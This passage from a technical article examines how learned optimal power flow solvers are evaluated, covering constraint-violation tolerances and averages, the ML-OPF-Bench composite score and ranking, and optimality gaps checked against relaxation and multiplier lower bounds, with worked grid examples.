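| Line flow, Kemabonta and colleagues | 0.1% of rating | 200 kVA on a 200 MVA line |
| Voltage, Kemabonta and colleagues | $10^{-4}$ p.u. | 35 V on a 345 kV bus |
| System balance, Giraud and colleagues | 1% of load | 132 MW on 793 buses |

The tolerance matters most for constraints that bind at the optimum. Suppose the cheapest dispatch runs ten generators at their maximum of 100 MW, and a neural network predicts each output with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.05 MW. Each prediction is above the limit half the time, so with Ipopt's tolerance all ten generators pass in only 0.1% of cases. A tolerance of 0.01 MW (the $10^{-4}$ p.u. of Chen and colleagues) raises that to 0.4%, and a tolerance of 0.1 MW raises it to 79%. The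 predictions are the same under all three tolerances, and errors of this size would make no practical difference to the grid.

Chen and colleagues get similar results for economic dispatch, a form of DC-OPF in which line limits are soft. On a 9,241-bus grid, DC3 balances supply and demand within the tolerance in only 29% of cases. But the average imbalance in the other 71% rounds to 0.00 p.u., so it is below 0.5 MW on a grid with a reference demand of about 312,000 MW. On the 300-bus grid, a plain neural network never meets the tolerance. Its typical imbalance is 50 MW, or 0.2% of demand, which would meet the 1% threshold of Giraud and colleagues.

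A tolerance is easier to trust if the reference solutions pass the same check. Kemabonta and colleagues tested three conventional solvers with their evaluator. Ipopt's solutions had no overloads and no bus mismatch above 0.001 MW. Solutions from PIPS, the solver in the open-source package pandapower, exceeded line ratings in 98.8% of the South Carolina cases. PIPS's violation tolerance of $5\times10^{-6}$ seems far too small to explain overloads of more than 0.1%, so PIPS was probably solving a slightly different problem.

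Comparing violations with the prediction error can also expose a faulty check. In *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow*, Liu, He and Chen (2026) trained a neural network for DC-OPF on 40,000 cases of the 118-bus grid. They report an average prediction error of 0.14%, yet the generator furthest outside its limits in each case exceeds them by 641 MW on average. If the reference output is within its limits, a prediction cannot exceed a limit by more than it differs from the reference. An average error of 0.14% across all generators adds up to about 6 MW at the grid's nominal load, so the largest violation could not average 641 MW. Either the reference solutions break the limits too, or the limits or units in the scoring are wrong. They instead suggest that the linear approximation is responsible.

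### Averages, maxima and shares

Let $v_{mk}$ be the violation of constraint $k$ in test case $m$, with $M$ cases, $K$ constraints of one type and a tolerance $\tau$. Three common figures measure size:

$$\text{overall mean}=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}v_{mk},\qquad\text{mean of maxima}=\frac1M\sum_m\max_k v_{mk},\qquad\text{overall maximum}=\max_{m,k}v_{mk}$$

Two others count how often violations occur:

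$$\text{share of constraints violated}=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_m\sum_k\mathbf 1[v_{mk}>\tau],\qquad\text{share of cases feasible}=\frac1M\sum_m\mathbf 1\Big[\max_k v_{mk}\le\tau\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A case is fully feasible only if it satisfies every type of constraint within that type's tolerance. An evaluator can also report quantiles of the per-case maxima, such as the 99th percentile, which 99% of cases do not exceed.

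Suppose a grid has 186 lines and, across 1,000 test cases, only one line in one case is overloaded, carrying 40% more than its rating. The overall mean violation is $0.4/186{,}000$, or about $2\times10^{-6}$. The mean of maxima is $0.4/1{,}000=4\times10^{-4}$, the overall maximum is 0.4, and 99.9% of cases are feasible. Only the overall maximum shows that a line was badly overloaded.

The table compares this with two other patterns, using a tolerance of 0.1% of the rating. In the first, a line is over its rating by 0.04% in every case. In the second, all 186 lines are over their ratings by 40% in the same case.

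| Figure | One line 40% over in one case | One line 0.04% over in every case | All lines 40% over in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0004 |
| Mean of maxima | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Overall maximum | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
| 99th percentile of case maxima | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Share of line limits violated | 0.0005% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Share of cases feasible | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

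The mean of maxima is the same for all three. It keeps the 185 healthy lines from diluting the overload, but the 999 healthy cases still dilute it. The 99th percentile misses the 40% overload because fewer than 1% of cases contain it.

Whether 99.9% is good enough depends on how often the operator uses the learned solver. With a dispatch every five minutes, or 288 a day, one failure in 1,000 means a failure about every three and a half days. Even if 1,000 independent test cases all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is almost one failure a day.

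Published results show the same contrast between averages and maxima. On the 300-bus grid, the basic voltage design of Giraud and colleagues exceeds the generators' active-power limits by 0.021 p.u. (2.1 MW) on average across 5,000 test cases, but the largest violation is 380 MW. On the 793-bus grid, the average is 0.1 MW and the maximum is 75 MW. The average voltage violation on the 300-bus grid rounds to zero, although the worst voltage is 0.13 p.u. outside its permitted range.

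A change in training can improve the average violation while worsening the maximum, or the reverse. Giraud and colleagues added a training penalty to reduce worst-case violations. On 118 buses, it lowers the voltage design's average active-power violation from 2.2 to 1.5 MW but raises the maximum from 121 to 148 MW. On 300 buses, it raises the average from 2.1 to 2.9 MW and lowers the maximum from 380 to 370 MW.

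The overall maximum depends on a single test case, so it doesn't show whether other cases had similarly large violations. Adding test cases can raise the maximum but never lower it, so maxima from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

Counting feasible cases avoids the dilution, but it doesn't measure how large the violations are or show partial progress. Kemabonta and colleagues tested GridSFM on a South Carolina grid before and after fine-tuning it on 1,000 cases from that grid. Every prediction overloaded at least one line in both tests, so the share of feasible cases stayed at zero, even though the median number of overloaded lines and transformers fell from 149 to 32.

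Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of feasible cases together with the average violation among the infeasible ones. On a 1,354-bus grid, an earlier neural design called DeepOPF balances supply and demand in 71% of cases, against 65% for DC3. But DeepOPF's typical imbalance in the remaining cases is 135 MW, compared with 4 MW for DC3. Reporting both figures also makes rounding visible. For one version of DC3 on 300 buses, Chen and colleagues report 100% feasible cases but an average violation of 0.16 p.u. among infeasible ones, so a few of the 5,000 test cases must have failed.

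Their average is a shifted geometric mean, which gives large values less weight:

$$\mu_s(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\log(x_i+s)\Big)-s$$

Chen and colleagues set the shift $s=1$ p.u. for violations. For imbalances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10 p.u., the ordinary mean is 3.4 p.u. and the shifted geometric mean is 1.37 p.u. The shifted geometric mean is reasonable for describing a typical failure, but it understates the total power that reserves would have to supply.

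### What PGLearn recommends reporting

No single figure does all of this, so Klamkin and colleagues recommend several in the PGLearn guidelines. For each test case and type of constraint, the evaluator calculates the average, largest and total violation, and the proportion of constraints violated. The evaluator then reports the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each measure over the test set.

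The standard deviation helps reveal rare failures. In the example with a single 40% overload, the mean of maxima is 0.0004 and the standard deviation is 0.0126, about thirty times as large. If every case instead had a 0.04% overload, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero.

A small average violation per generator can add up to a large total. If the average of 2.1 MW that Giraud and colleagues report covers all 69 generators on the 300-bus grid, the violations total about 145 MW per case.

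Klamkin and colleagues also recommend measuring the distance from the prediction to the nearest feasible solution. This requires a separate optimisation for each case, which keeps the original constraints but minimises the distance to the prediction instead of the cost. They warn that a prediction with small violations can still be far from feasible. Suppose a line is overloaded by 1 MW, and the only generators that can adjust their output are far away, so shifting output between them changes the line's flow by just 2% of the amount shifted. Removing the overload then requires shifting 50 MW.

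AC-OPF has seven types of constraint if active balance, reactive balance, active output, reactive output, voltage, angle difference and line flow each count as one. The full set of four figures for each type, summarised in three ways, comes to 84 numbers per grid, not counting measures of distance, cost or speed. A shorter set is reasonable for a benchmark that compares a dozen methods on several grids.

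### A composite score that adds different quantities

ML-OPF-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, combines violations into a single score. It covers three purely data-driven methods, six that build the constraints into training and four hybrids that add some form of optimisation or correction. Every method uses the same 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test cases for each of three grids, which have 30, 118 and 300 buses.

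All AC methods go through a common evaluator. It keeps only the generator setpoints, even if the neural network predicts the voltage at every bus, and calculates the remaining variables with a power flow. This calculation enforces power balance, so the score needs no term for it.

For each type of limit, Liu and colleagues compute the mean of maxima. They then add the results with equal weights:

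$$v_{\text{total}}=v_{P}+v_{P,\text{slack}}+v_{Q}+v_{V}+v_{S}$$

The terms cover active output of the non-slack generators, active output of the slack generator, reactive output, voltage and line flow. The first four are in per unit, and the last is a fraction of the line's rating. A value of 0.05 thus means 5 MW for a generator, 5% of the rating for a line and 0.05 p.u. for a voltage, which differ greatly in severity. Reserves routinely cover a 5 MW shortfall, but a voltage 0.05 p.u. below PJM's baseline band is already at the load-dump limit.

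The table shows the components for five methods on the 300-bus grid, with power converted to megawatts and megavars. It omits the slack generator, which contributes at most 0.3 MW for these methods.

| Method | Active output | Reactive output | Voltage | Line overload | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 21.6 MW | 21.7 Mvar | 0.004 p.u. | 1.3% | 0.451 |
| Linear regression | 40.9 MW | 14.5 Mvar | 0.006 p.u. | 1.1% | 0.572 |
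| Network trained with fixed penalties | 12.9 MW | 37.4 Mvar | 0.074 p.u. | 10.6% | 0.686 |
| Network trained on optimality conditions | 22.2 MW | 88.9 Mvar | 0.008 p.u. | 0.8% | 1.128 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 MW | 352.8 Mvar | 0.067 p.u. | 51.7% | 4.113 |

Active and reactive power violations make up 96% of the plain network's score, so doubling its voltage and line violations would hardly change the total.

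The result also depends on the base power, which is only a convention. On the usual 100 MVA base, the network trained with penalties scores better than the one trained on optimality conditions (0.686 against 1.128). On a 1,000 MVA base, the power terms shrink by a factor of ten while the voltage and line terms stay the same. The scores become 0.231 and 0.127, so the network trained on optimality conditions scores better.

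Neither order is obviously right. The network trained on optimality conditions has much smaller voltage and line violations, but those figures depend partly on how the evaluator calculates power flow. It holds the voltage at each generator bus even when the generator exceeds its reactive limit. A real generator could not do this, so the actual voltages and flows would differ from the ones in the table.

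### How the plain network comes first

ML-OPF-Bench ranks methods on four objectives: the composite score, prediction error, the size of the cost gap and computing time. On each grid, one method dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. Methods that no other method dominates are on level 1. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives level 2, and so on. Liu and colleagues order the methods by their average level over the three grids and break ties by win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a method wins. Each pair of methods is compared twelve times, once per objective on each grid, and a tied comparison counts as half a win.

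For AC-OPF, the plain neural network ranks first with a win rate of 79.6%. Linear regression is second (72.3%), and feasibility recovery, a hybrid that solves the OPF problem again if the prediction fails a check, is third (71.2%). The three are ranked by win rate because they are all on level 1 on every grid.

The plain network ranks first, but its dispatches can still be infeasible. On the 300-bus grid, the worst non-slack generator in each case is 21.6 MW outside its limits on average, and the worst line is 1.3% over its rating. Feasibility recovery has a composite score of 0.074 there, about a sixth of the plain network's 0.451, and its prediction error and cost gap are also smaller. But it does not dominate the plain network, because it takes 1,553 milliseconds per case instead of 18.

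Speed also limits feasibility recovery's win rate in the tie-break. The method is the slowest on all three grids, so it loses three of its twelve comparisons with each rival and cannot win more than 75%, however well it satisfies the constraints. Constraint violation also accounts for three of the twelve comparisons, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. Against a composite score of 0.451, a score of 0.450 counts as the same win as a score of zero.

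The fastest method on a grid is always on level 1, because another method would have to be at least as fast to dominate it. On 300 buses, reinforcement learning is the fastest at 17.80 milliseconds per case, while the network trained with fixed penalties takes 17.87. That 0.07-millisecond advantage is enough to put reinforcement learning on level 1, even though the most overloaded line in its solutions exceeds its rating by 52% on average.

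A ranking like this can show which trade-offs are available, and Liu and colleagues publish every component separately. But a grid operator choosing a solver would do better to set tolerances first, discard the methods that exceed them too often, and compare the rest on cost and speed.

### Cases that drop out of the score

The power flow calculation sometimes fails to converge, either because no possible grid state matches the setpoints or because the iterations fail to find one that does. There are then no voltages or flows to check. ML-OPF-Bench computes its AC accuracy, violation and cost figures only over the cases that converge.

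Leaving out cases that don't converge makes no difference on the 30-bus and 118-bus test sets, because every case converges for every method. On the 300-bus set, the graph neural network converges in 37.8% of cases. The active-set method, which predicts which generator limits will bind and derives a dispatch from them, converges in 3.3%, so its published violations cover only the 33 cases out of 1,000 that converged.

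On 300 buses, the graph network produced no usable operating point in 622 of the 1,000 cases, while the plain network converged in all of them. The graph network still ranks higher on average cost gap, at 0.062% compared with 0.701%. Its average leaves out the failed cases, which are probably among its worst predictions, so it makes the method look better than it is.

Liu and colleagues report the convergence rate beside every score, which helps. An evaluator can also count each failure as infeasible when calculating the share of feasible cases, which would then be at most 37.8% for the graph network and 3.3% for the active-set method. Quantiles can include failures too, if the evaluator treats them as worse than any finite violation. The graph network's median violation would then have no finite value, because more than half its cases failed. An average cannot include failures without an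 arbitrary penalty.

Cases can also drop out earlier, when the reference solver finds no solution. Kemabonta and colleagues reported such cases. Ipopt failed to converge on 12 of their 500 South Carolina cases, which suggests, but does not prove, that those 12 had no feasible dispatch. GridSFM returned a prediction for all 500. It also has an output meant to indicate whether a case is feasible. The original model flagged every case as infeasible at a threshold of 0.5, and after fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 cases it flagged none.

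## Compute the optimality gap against a sound reference

For a single test case, the optimality gap compares the cost of the predicted dispatch, $\hat f$, with the cost of the reference solution, $f_{\text{ref}}$:

$$g=\frac{\hat f-f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{ref}}}$$

A predicted dispatch that costs \$101,000 an hour against a reference of \$100,000 has a gap of 1%. If a power flow calculation completes the prediction, $\hat f$ has to include the cost of the slack generator's final output, because that output changes to compensate for errors in the other generators' outputs.

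The denominator is the total cost, including the fixed costs $\alpha_i$ that dispatch cannot change. If \$50,000 of the \$100,000 is fixed, the same prediction's excess cost is 2% of the cost that dispatch can change. Gaps on grids with different cost data are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Signed and absolute gaps

Song and colleagues keep the sign of the gap, while Kemabonta and colleagues take its absolute value. A negative gap means that the prediction is cheaper than the reference, usually because it violates constraints. The choice matters once an evaluator averages over test cases. Suppose three learned solvers face the same five cases:

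| Learned solver | Gaps in the five cases | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Median absolute gap | Largest absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4%, −4%, +1%, −1%, 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| B | +0.1% four times, +9.6% once | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| C | +2% every time | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Solver A looks perfect on the mean signed gap because its errors cancel. Solver B looks nearly perfect on the median gap because its one very expensive dispatch barely affects the median. The mean absolute gap is the same for all three.

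Reporting the standard deviation, as Klamkin and colleagues recommend, also helps here. The standard deviation of the signed gaps is 2.6 percentage points for A, 3.8 for B and zero for C, so the mean and standard deviation together distinguish the three.

The signed mean is still useful for estimating total spending if each case is weighted by its reference cost. Suppose one hour has a reference cost of \$200,000 and a gap of +1%, and another has a reference cost of \$50,000 and a gap of −4%. The unweighted mean gap is −1.5%, but total spending equals the reference total of \$250,000. The 2.39% gap that Song and colleagues report for GraphOPF, their own neural solver, on a 2,312-bus grid matches the percentage difference between the average costs, 463,082 and 452,259.

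### When the reference is only a local optimum

The optimality gap is only as reliable as the reference solution. AC-OPF is non-convex, so Ipopt's solution may be only a local optimum, which is the cheapest solution nearby but not overall. A feasible prediction could then cost less than the reference.

*A New Perspective on Optimal Power Flow* (2026) includes a five-bus grid where this could happen. The grid has two solutions, one costing 14% more than the other. MIPS, the solver in the open-source package MATPOWER, found only one of them even when it started from several points. If the more expensive solution were the reference, a prediction that matched it would have a gap of zero, and a prediction of the true optimum would have a gap of −12%.

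Such cases seem to be rare on the usual test grids. In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) ran Ipopt from 27 starting points on each of 15 scenarios, on grids of up to 4,661 buses. In every scenario, all feasible solutions had practically the same cost. *Strengthening the SDP Relaxation of AC Power Flows* (2015) also concludes that solvers such as Ipopt find the global optimum in the vast majority of test cases.

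Repeated starts can't rule out a cheaper solution that none of them reached. To rule one out, an evaluator needs a lower bound, a number known to be no higher than the cost of any feasible dispatch.

### Lower bounds from relaxations

A relaxation loosens the constraints so that the problem keeps every feasible dispatch and also admits some infeasible ones. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher than the true minimum. If the relaxed problem is convex, a solver can reliably find its global optimum.

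An, Crozier and Dey (2026), in *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening*, describe the standard construction. It replaces the products of voltages with new variables:

$$c_{ii}=V_i^2,\qquad c_{ij}=V_iV_j\cos\theta_{ij},\qquad s_{ij}=V_iV_j\sin\theta_{ij}$$

The balance equations are linear in these variables. For active power, the right-hand side becomes $\sum_j(G_{ij}c_{ij}+B_{ij}s_{ij})$. The difficulty moves into the relation between the variables. Since $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$, real voltages always satisfy

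$$c_{ij}^2+s_{ij}^2=c_{ii}\,c_{jj}$$

Changing this "=" to "≤" and dropping the equation that ties $c_{ij}$ and $s_{ij}$ to the bus angles gives a convex problem called the second-order cone relaxation. Two other common relaxations usually give higher lower bounds but take longer to solve. The quadratic convex (QC) relaxation adds limits on the sine and cosine terms, and the semidefinite (SDP) relaxation constrains all the voltage products together as one matrix.

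Let $L$ be the lower bound and $f^*$ the true optimal cost, so that $L\le f^*\le f_{\text{ref}}$. The relaxation gap is $r=(f_{\text{ref}}-L)/f_{\text{ref}}$. A feasible prediction with a measured gap $g$ then has a true gap of at most

$$\frac{\hat f-f^*}{f^*}\ \le\ \frac{\hat f-L}{L}=\frac{g+r}{1-r}$$

Suppose the reference costs \$100,000, the prediction \$101,000 and the relaxation \$98,000. The measured gap is 1% and the relaxation gap is 2%, so the true gap is at most $0.03/0.98=3.1\%$. It is also at least 1%, because the reference is feasible and the optimum therefore costs no more than \$100,000. This assumes the prediction is feasible, and any prediction that costs less than \$98,000 must violate a constraint.

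DC-OPF does not provide a lower bound. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (Keskin, 2026) points out that it is an approximation of AC-OPF, not a relaxation. Fixing every voltage at 1.0 p.u. rules out dispatches that are feasible on the real grid, so the DC-OPF cost can be higher or lower than the true optimum.

### Lower bounds from multipliers

Multipliers give a lower bound in another way. Write the problem as minimising $f(x)$ subject to $h(x)=0$ and $g(x)\ge0$, where $g$ now stands for the limits. For any multipliers $\lambda$ and any $\mu\ge0$, the bound is

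$$L(\lambda,\mu)=\min_x\ \left[f(x)-\lambda^\top h(x)-\mu^\top g(x)\right]$$

For a feasible $x$, the term with $h$ is zero and the term with $g$ is zero or negative, so the bracket is at most $f(x)$. The minimum of the bracket over all $x$ is therefore at most the optimal cost.

Take a grid with a demand of 100 MW and two generators. The first costs \$20 per MWh and can produce up to 80 MW, and the second costs \$50 and can produce up to 100 MW. The optimum uses 80 MW from the first and 20 MW from the second, at \$2,600 an hour. Keep the output limits and put a multiplier $\lambda$ on the balance equation:

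$$L(\lambda)=\min_{0\le p_1\le80,\ 0\le p_2\le100}\ \left[20p_1+50p_2-\lambda(p_1+p_2-100)\right]$$

With $\lambda=50$, the minimum is \$2,600, which equals the optimal cost. With $\lambda=40$, it is \$2,400, a looser but still valid lower bound. A prediction of 78 MW and 22 MW costs \$2,660, so its gap is at most 2.3% using the first bound and at most 10.8% using the second.

A neural network can therefore predict the multipliers too. If the problem is convex and the predicted multipliers satisfy the dual problem's constraints, inaccuracy only loosens the bound. Klamkin and colleagues cite work that does this, and PGLearn includes dual solutions for the second-order cone relaxation of every case. For AC-OPF itself, the minimisation over $x$ is non-convex. Evaluating the bracket at Ipopt's solution with Ipopt's multipliers does not give a valid bound, because another $x$ may make the bracket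 smaller.

### How tight the bounds are

A lower bound is useful only if it is close to the reference. Wang, Magron and Lasserre (2021), in *Certifying Global Optimality of AC-OPF Solutions via sparse polynomial optimization*, tested the hard cases in PGLib, the library that supplies most of the standard test grids. They chose 115 cases in which the second-order cone relaxation leaves a gap above 1%. The SDP relaxation brought 29 of them to within 1%, and a stronger relaxation brought in another 29. These are some of their relaxation gaps:

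| Grid | Operating conditions | SDP relaxation | Stronger relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | Typical | 1.94% | 0.00% |
| 2,312 buses | Typical | 1.58% | 0.62% |
| 30 buses | Congested | 42.96% | 0.01% |
| 118 buses | Congested | 20.02% | 8.56% |
| 89 buses | Congested | 21.35% | 20.29% |
| 3,970 buses | Congested | 29.17% | 24.73% |

A large relaxation gap does not show that the reference is poor, because the bound may be loose. On the congested 30-bus grid, the SDP bound is little more than half the cost of the local solution, but the stronger relaxation proves that this solution is within 0.01% of the optimum. For the 89-bus and 3,970-bus grids, these results do not show whether the gap comes from a poor reference or a loose bound.

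Local solutions are a more reliable reference on smaller grids. According to Wang and colleagues, *Proving Global Optimality of ACOPF Solutions* (Gopinath, Hijazi and colleagues, 2019) proves that they are within 1% of the optimum for every PGLib case with up to 300 buses. The method is bound tightening, which uses the relaxation to narrow each variable's range and then solves the relaxation again with the narrower ranges. These cases cover the three grid sizes in ML-OPF-Bench, but the proofs apply to PGLib's own load patterns and not to the thousands of variations in a test set.

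The choice of relaxation can affect the gap more than the choice of grid. On the 118-bus grid, Nair and colleagues obtained a gap of at most 0.016% with a tightened QC relaxation. The linear relaxation of An and colleagues takes less computation to solve but leaves a gap of 15.75% on the same grid, even after tightening. Its gap is 0.06% on a 200-bus grid and averages about 4% over 21 grids.

Computing time is the main obstacle to bounding every case in a test set. An and colleagues typically needed 2,566 seconds per case when they tightened the variable ranges separately for each load pattern. When they instead computed one set of ranges that holds for all loads within 10% of nominal and reused it, the time per case fell to about 9 seconds and the average gap rose from 3.8% to 4.3%. Nair and colleagues skipped the tightening on their grids of 500 buses or more because it took too long, and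 their gaps on those grids were about 0.2% to 2%.

These bounds limit what a very small measured gap can show. GraphOPF's average gap on the Korean grid is 0.03%, so its dispatches cost almost the same as the solver's, but Song and colleagues say that their reference is not necessarily globally optimal, and they give no lower bound. On the 2,312-bus grid, the measured gap is 2.39%. If the predictions were feasible and the relaxation gap were 0.62% for every load pattern in the study, the true gap would be no more than 3.0%.

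### How far conventional solvers agree

An easier check is to solve the test cases with more than one conventional solver. Kemabonta and colleagues used Ipopt, MIPS and PIPS to solve 500 scenarios for each of their two synthetic grids. Ipopt and MIPS failed on the same few scenarios. Where they converged, the median relative difference between the costs they found was $8.9\times10^{-10}$ on the Texas grid and $1.3\times10^{-8}$ on the South Carolina grid. On a cost of \$1 million an hour, the larger difference is about one cent an hour.

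PIPS did not agree as well. Its median difference from Ipopt was 0.002% in Texas but 0.9% in South Carolina, where almost all its solutions overloaded lines. It also converged on six more South Carolina scenarios than the other two solvers, possibly because its line limits were looser. Kemabonta and colleagues therefore used only Ipopt as the reference. If they had used PIPS, Ipopt's solutions in South Carolina would have had a median gap of about 0.9%, nearly as large as the 1.08% gap of their best GridSFM model there.

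If Ipopt and MIPS agree, a coding error or a loose tolerance is unlikely, but both may have settled on the same local optimum, since both are interior-point solvers, which approach the optimum from inside the limits. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the average costs from Ipopt and MadNLP differ by 0.003% or less on four public grids. The same caution applies there, since MadNLP is based on Ipopt.

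A reference can also be missing. Song and colleagues tested GraphOPF on 23 snapshots from one day on the Korean grid. The MATPOWER solver failed to converge on five of them, so the reported gaps, between 0.11% and 0.84%, cover only the other 18.

### What counts as a small gap

DC-OPF, a linear approximation that schedules no generation for losses, is a useful baseline because it is fast and needs no training. Kemabonta and colleagues compared its cost with Ipopt's and found median absolute gaps of 2.24% in Texas and 2.42% in South Carolina. A learned AC-OPF solver with a 2% gap is therefore hardly closer to the reference cost than DC-OPF.

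GridSFM does not always beat this baseline:

| Method | Median gap, Texas | Median gap, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| DC-OPF | 2.24% | 2.42% |
| GridSFM without fine-tuning | 5.36% | 46.0% |
| GridSFM fine-tuned on 10 cases | 0.87% | 4.51% |
| GridSFM fine-tuned on 100 cases | 0.44% | 8.56% |
| GridSFM fine-tuned on 1,000 cases | 1.36% | 1.08% |

All three fine-tuned versions beat DC-OPF in Texas, but only the version trained on 1,000 cases beats it in South Carolina. More training data did not always reduce the gap. Kemabonta and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how they selected each model.

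Even a gap well below the DC-OPF baseline is expensive on a large grid. PGLib's 1,888-bus model of the French grid has a demand of 59 GW, and Wang and colleagues list a local solution that costs \$1.4025 million an hour. A 1% gap would then cost about \$14,000 an hour, \$337,000 a day, or \$123 million a year if demand and costs stayed at that level.

The best lower bound that Wang and colleagues found for this grid is 1.92%, or \$26,900 an hour, below the local solution. The local solution may be optimal, or it may cost up to that much more than the optimum. A feasible prediction that costs 1% more than the local solution therefore costs between \$14,000 and \$41,000 an hour more than the true optimum.

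## Read the gap and the prediction error against the violations

The cost range for the French grid holds only if the prediction is feasible. An infeasible dispatch can cost less than the optimum, more than it, or the same. The multipliers at the optimum largely determine which, because they measure how much the cost changes when a constraint shifts.

### How a violation changes the cost

As with the lower bounds, the problem is to minimise $f(x)$ subject to equations $h_k(x)=0$ and limits $g_k(x)\ge0$. The vector $x$ contains every variable, including voltages and angles. For a balance equation, let $h_k$ be supply minus demand at the bus. At an optimum $x^*$, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions require

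$$\nabla f(x^*)=\sum_k\lambda_k\nabla h_k(x^*)+\sum_k\mu_k\nabla g_k(x^*)$$

Let the prediction be $\hat x=x^*+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small error. To first order, the cost changes by $\nabla f(x^*)\cdot\Delta$, so

$$f(\hat x)-f(x^*)\approx\sum_k\lambda_k\,\nabla h_k(x^*)\cdot\Delta+\sum_k\mu_k\,\nabla g_k(x^*)\cdot\Delta$$

Every $h_k$ is zero at the optimum, so $\nabla h_k(x^*)\cdot\Delta$ is approximately $h_k(\hat x)$. The same holds for a binding limit, whose $g_k$ is also zero at the optimum. A limit that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero, so its term disappears. Now write $s_k=-h_k(\hat x)$ for the shortfall in an equation and $e_k=-g_k(\hat x)$ for the excess over a limit:

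$$f(\hat x)-f(x^*)\approx-\sum_k\lambda_k s_k-\sum_k\mu_k e_k$$

To first order, the cost difference is minus the sum of each constraint's multiplier times its residual $e_k$. Exceeding a binding limit therefore lowers the cost, while staying inside it makes $e_k$ negative and raises the cost. Leaving a bus short of power saves what that power would have cost.

A feasible prediction has no shortfalls and no positive excesses, so its gap can't be negative if the reference is the true optimum. A negative gap therefore means that the prediction is infeasible or the reference is not the true optimum. A gap of zero or more does not show whether the prediction is feasible, because the terms in the gap can cancel.

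### A two-bus example

In an example grid with two buses, one bus has a generator that costs \$20 per MWh, and the other has a 300 MW load and a generator that costs \$50 per MWh. The line between them can carry up to 200 MW. The cheapest dispatch sends 200 MW over the line and generates the remaining 100 MW at the load's bus. This costs \$4,000 plus \$5,000, or \$9,000 an hour.

One more megawatt of line capacity would replace a megawatt at \$50 with one at \$20, so the line limit has a multiplier of 30. Because the line is full, one more megawatt of demand would have to come from the \$50 generator beside the load, so the balance equation at the load bus has a multiplier of 50.

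| Dispatch | Cheap generator | Expensive generator | Violation | Hourly cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 200 MW | 100 MW | None | \$9,000 | 0% |
| Line not full | 194 MW | 106 MW | None | \$9,180 | +2% |
| Line overloaded | 206 MW | 94 MW | 3% overload | \$8,820 | −2% |
| Demand unserved | 200 MW | 97 MW | 3 MW short | \$8,850 | −1.7% |
| Overload and surplus | 206 MW | 97.6 MW | 3% overload, 3.6 MW too much | \$9,000 | 0% |
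| No generation | 0 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW short | \$0 | −100% |

The formula is exact here because both costs are linear. Sending 206 MW exceeds the line limit by 6 MW, which saves $6\times30=180$ dollars. Leaving 3 MW unserved saves $3\times50=150$ dollars. In the fifth row, the overload saves \$180 and the surplus power costs \$180, so a dispatch with two violations has the same cost as the optimum.

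The last row shows the cheapest dispatch. Chen and colleagues describe it as the trivial solution to minimising generation cost without the balance constraint. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they reproduced a method that trains on cost and penalties. The neural network learned dispatches outside the generators' limits, whose calculated cost was spuriously low.

Their reinforcement-learning method gives results like the third row on a real test case, the 30-bus DC grid. Its dispatches cost 24.5% less than the reference on average. They balance supply and demand and keep every generator within its limits, but the most overloaded line in each case exceeds its rating by 33% on average.

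Averaging signed gaps over many cases adds another way for violations to cancel. Suppose a learned solver for the two-bus grid always balances supply and demand, but its line flow has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 MW. Half its dispatches then overload the line, by 4.8 MW on average, and the other half leave capacity unused, so the mean gap is exactly zero. The mean absolute gap is 1.6%, but it would also be 1.6% for a solver that never overloaded the line and always left 4.8 MW of its capacity unused.

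### Violations that do not affect the cost

Suppose a neural network that also predicts angles gets both generators right in the two-bus example, but its angle difference implies a flow of 206 MW. The cheap generator's bus is then 6 MW short, the load bus has a surplus of 6 MW and the line is 6 MW over its limit. With a multiplier of 20 at the cheap generator's bus, the three terms are

$$-20\times6+50\times6-30\times6=0$$

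The cost depends only on the generators' active outputs, so an error in the predicted angles or voltages can produce power-balance mismatches of any size without changing the optimality gap.

Mismatches can also cancel when they come from the generator outputs. On a grid without losses or congestion, every bus has the same balance multiplier $\lambda$, so the balance terms add up to $\lambda$ times the net shortfall. If one generator produces 50 MW too little and an equally expensive one elsewhere produces 50 MW too much, the cost does not change.

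A limit that doesn't bind at the optimum has a multiplier of zero, but a prediction can still violate it. For example, two identical generators supply a 200 MW load, each over its own 105 MW line. Each has the cost curve $20p+0.05p^2$, so the optimum is 100 MW from each, at \$5,000 an hour. A prediction of 110 MW and 90 MW overloads one line by 4.8% and costs \$5,010 an hour. The gap is +0.2%, which looks like that of a good, slightly cautious prediction.

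The \$10 comes from the curvature of the cost, which the first-order formula leaves out. This extra cost grows with the square of the error, so it is very small for small errors. Halving the error to 5 MW would reduce it to \$2.50. A 10% error in both generators therefore produces a gap of only 0.2%, even though the line flows are also wrong by 10%.

The same shortfall also changes the gap less on a larger grid. On the French grid, where the total cost is about \$1.4 million an hour, leaving 100 MW unserved for an hour at a bus where power costs \$50 per MWh would save \$5,000, or 0.36% of the total. That shortfall would be a third of the load in the two-bus example.

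### GridSFM on two synthetic grids

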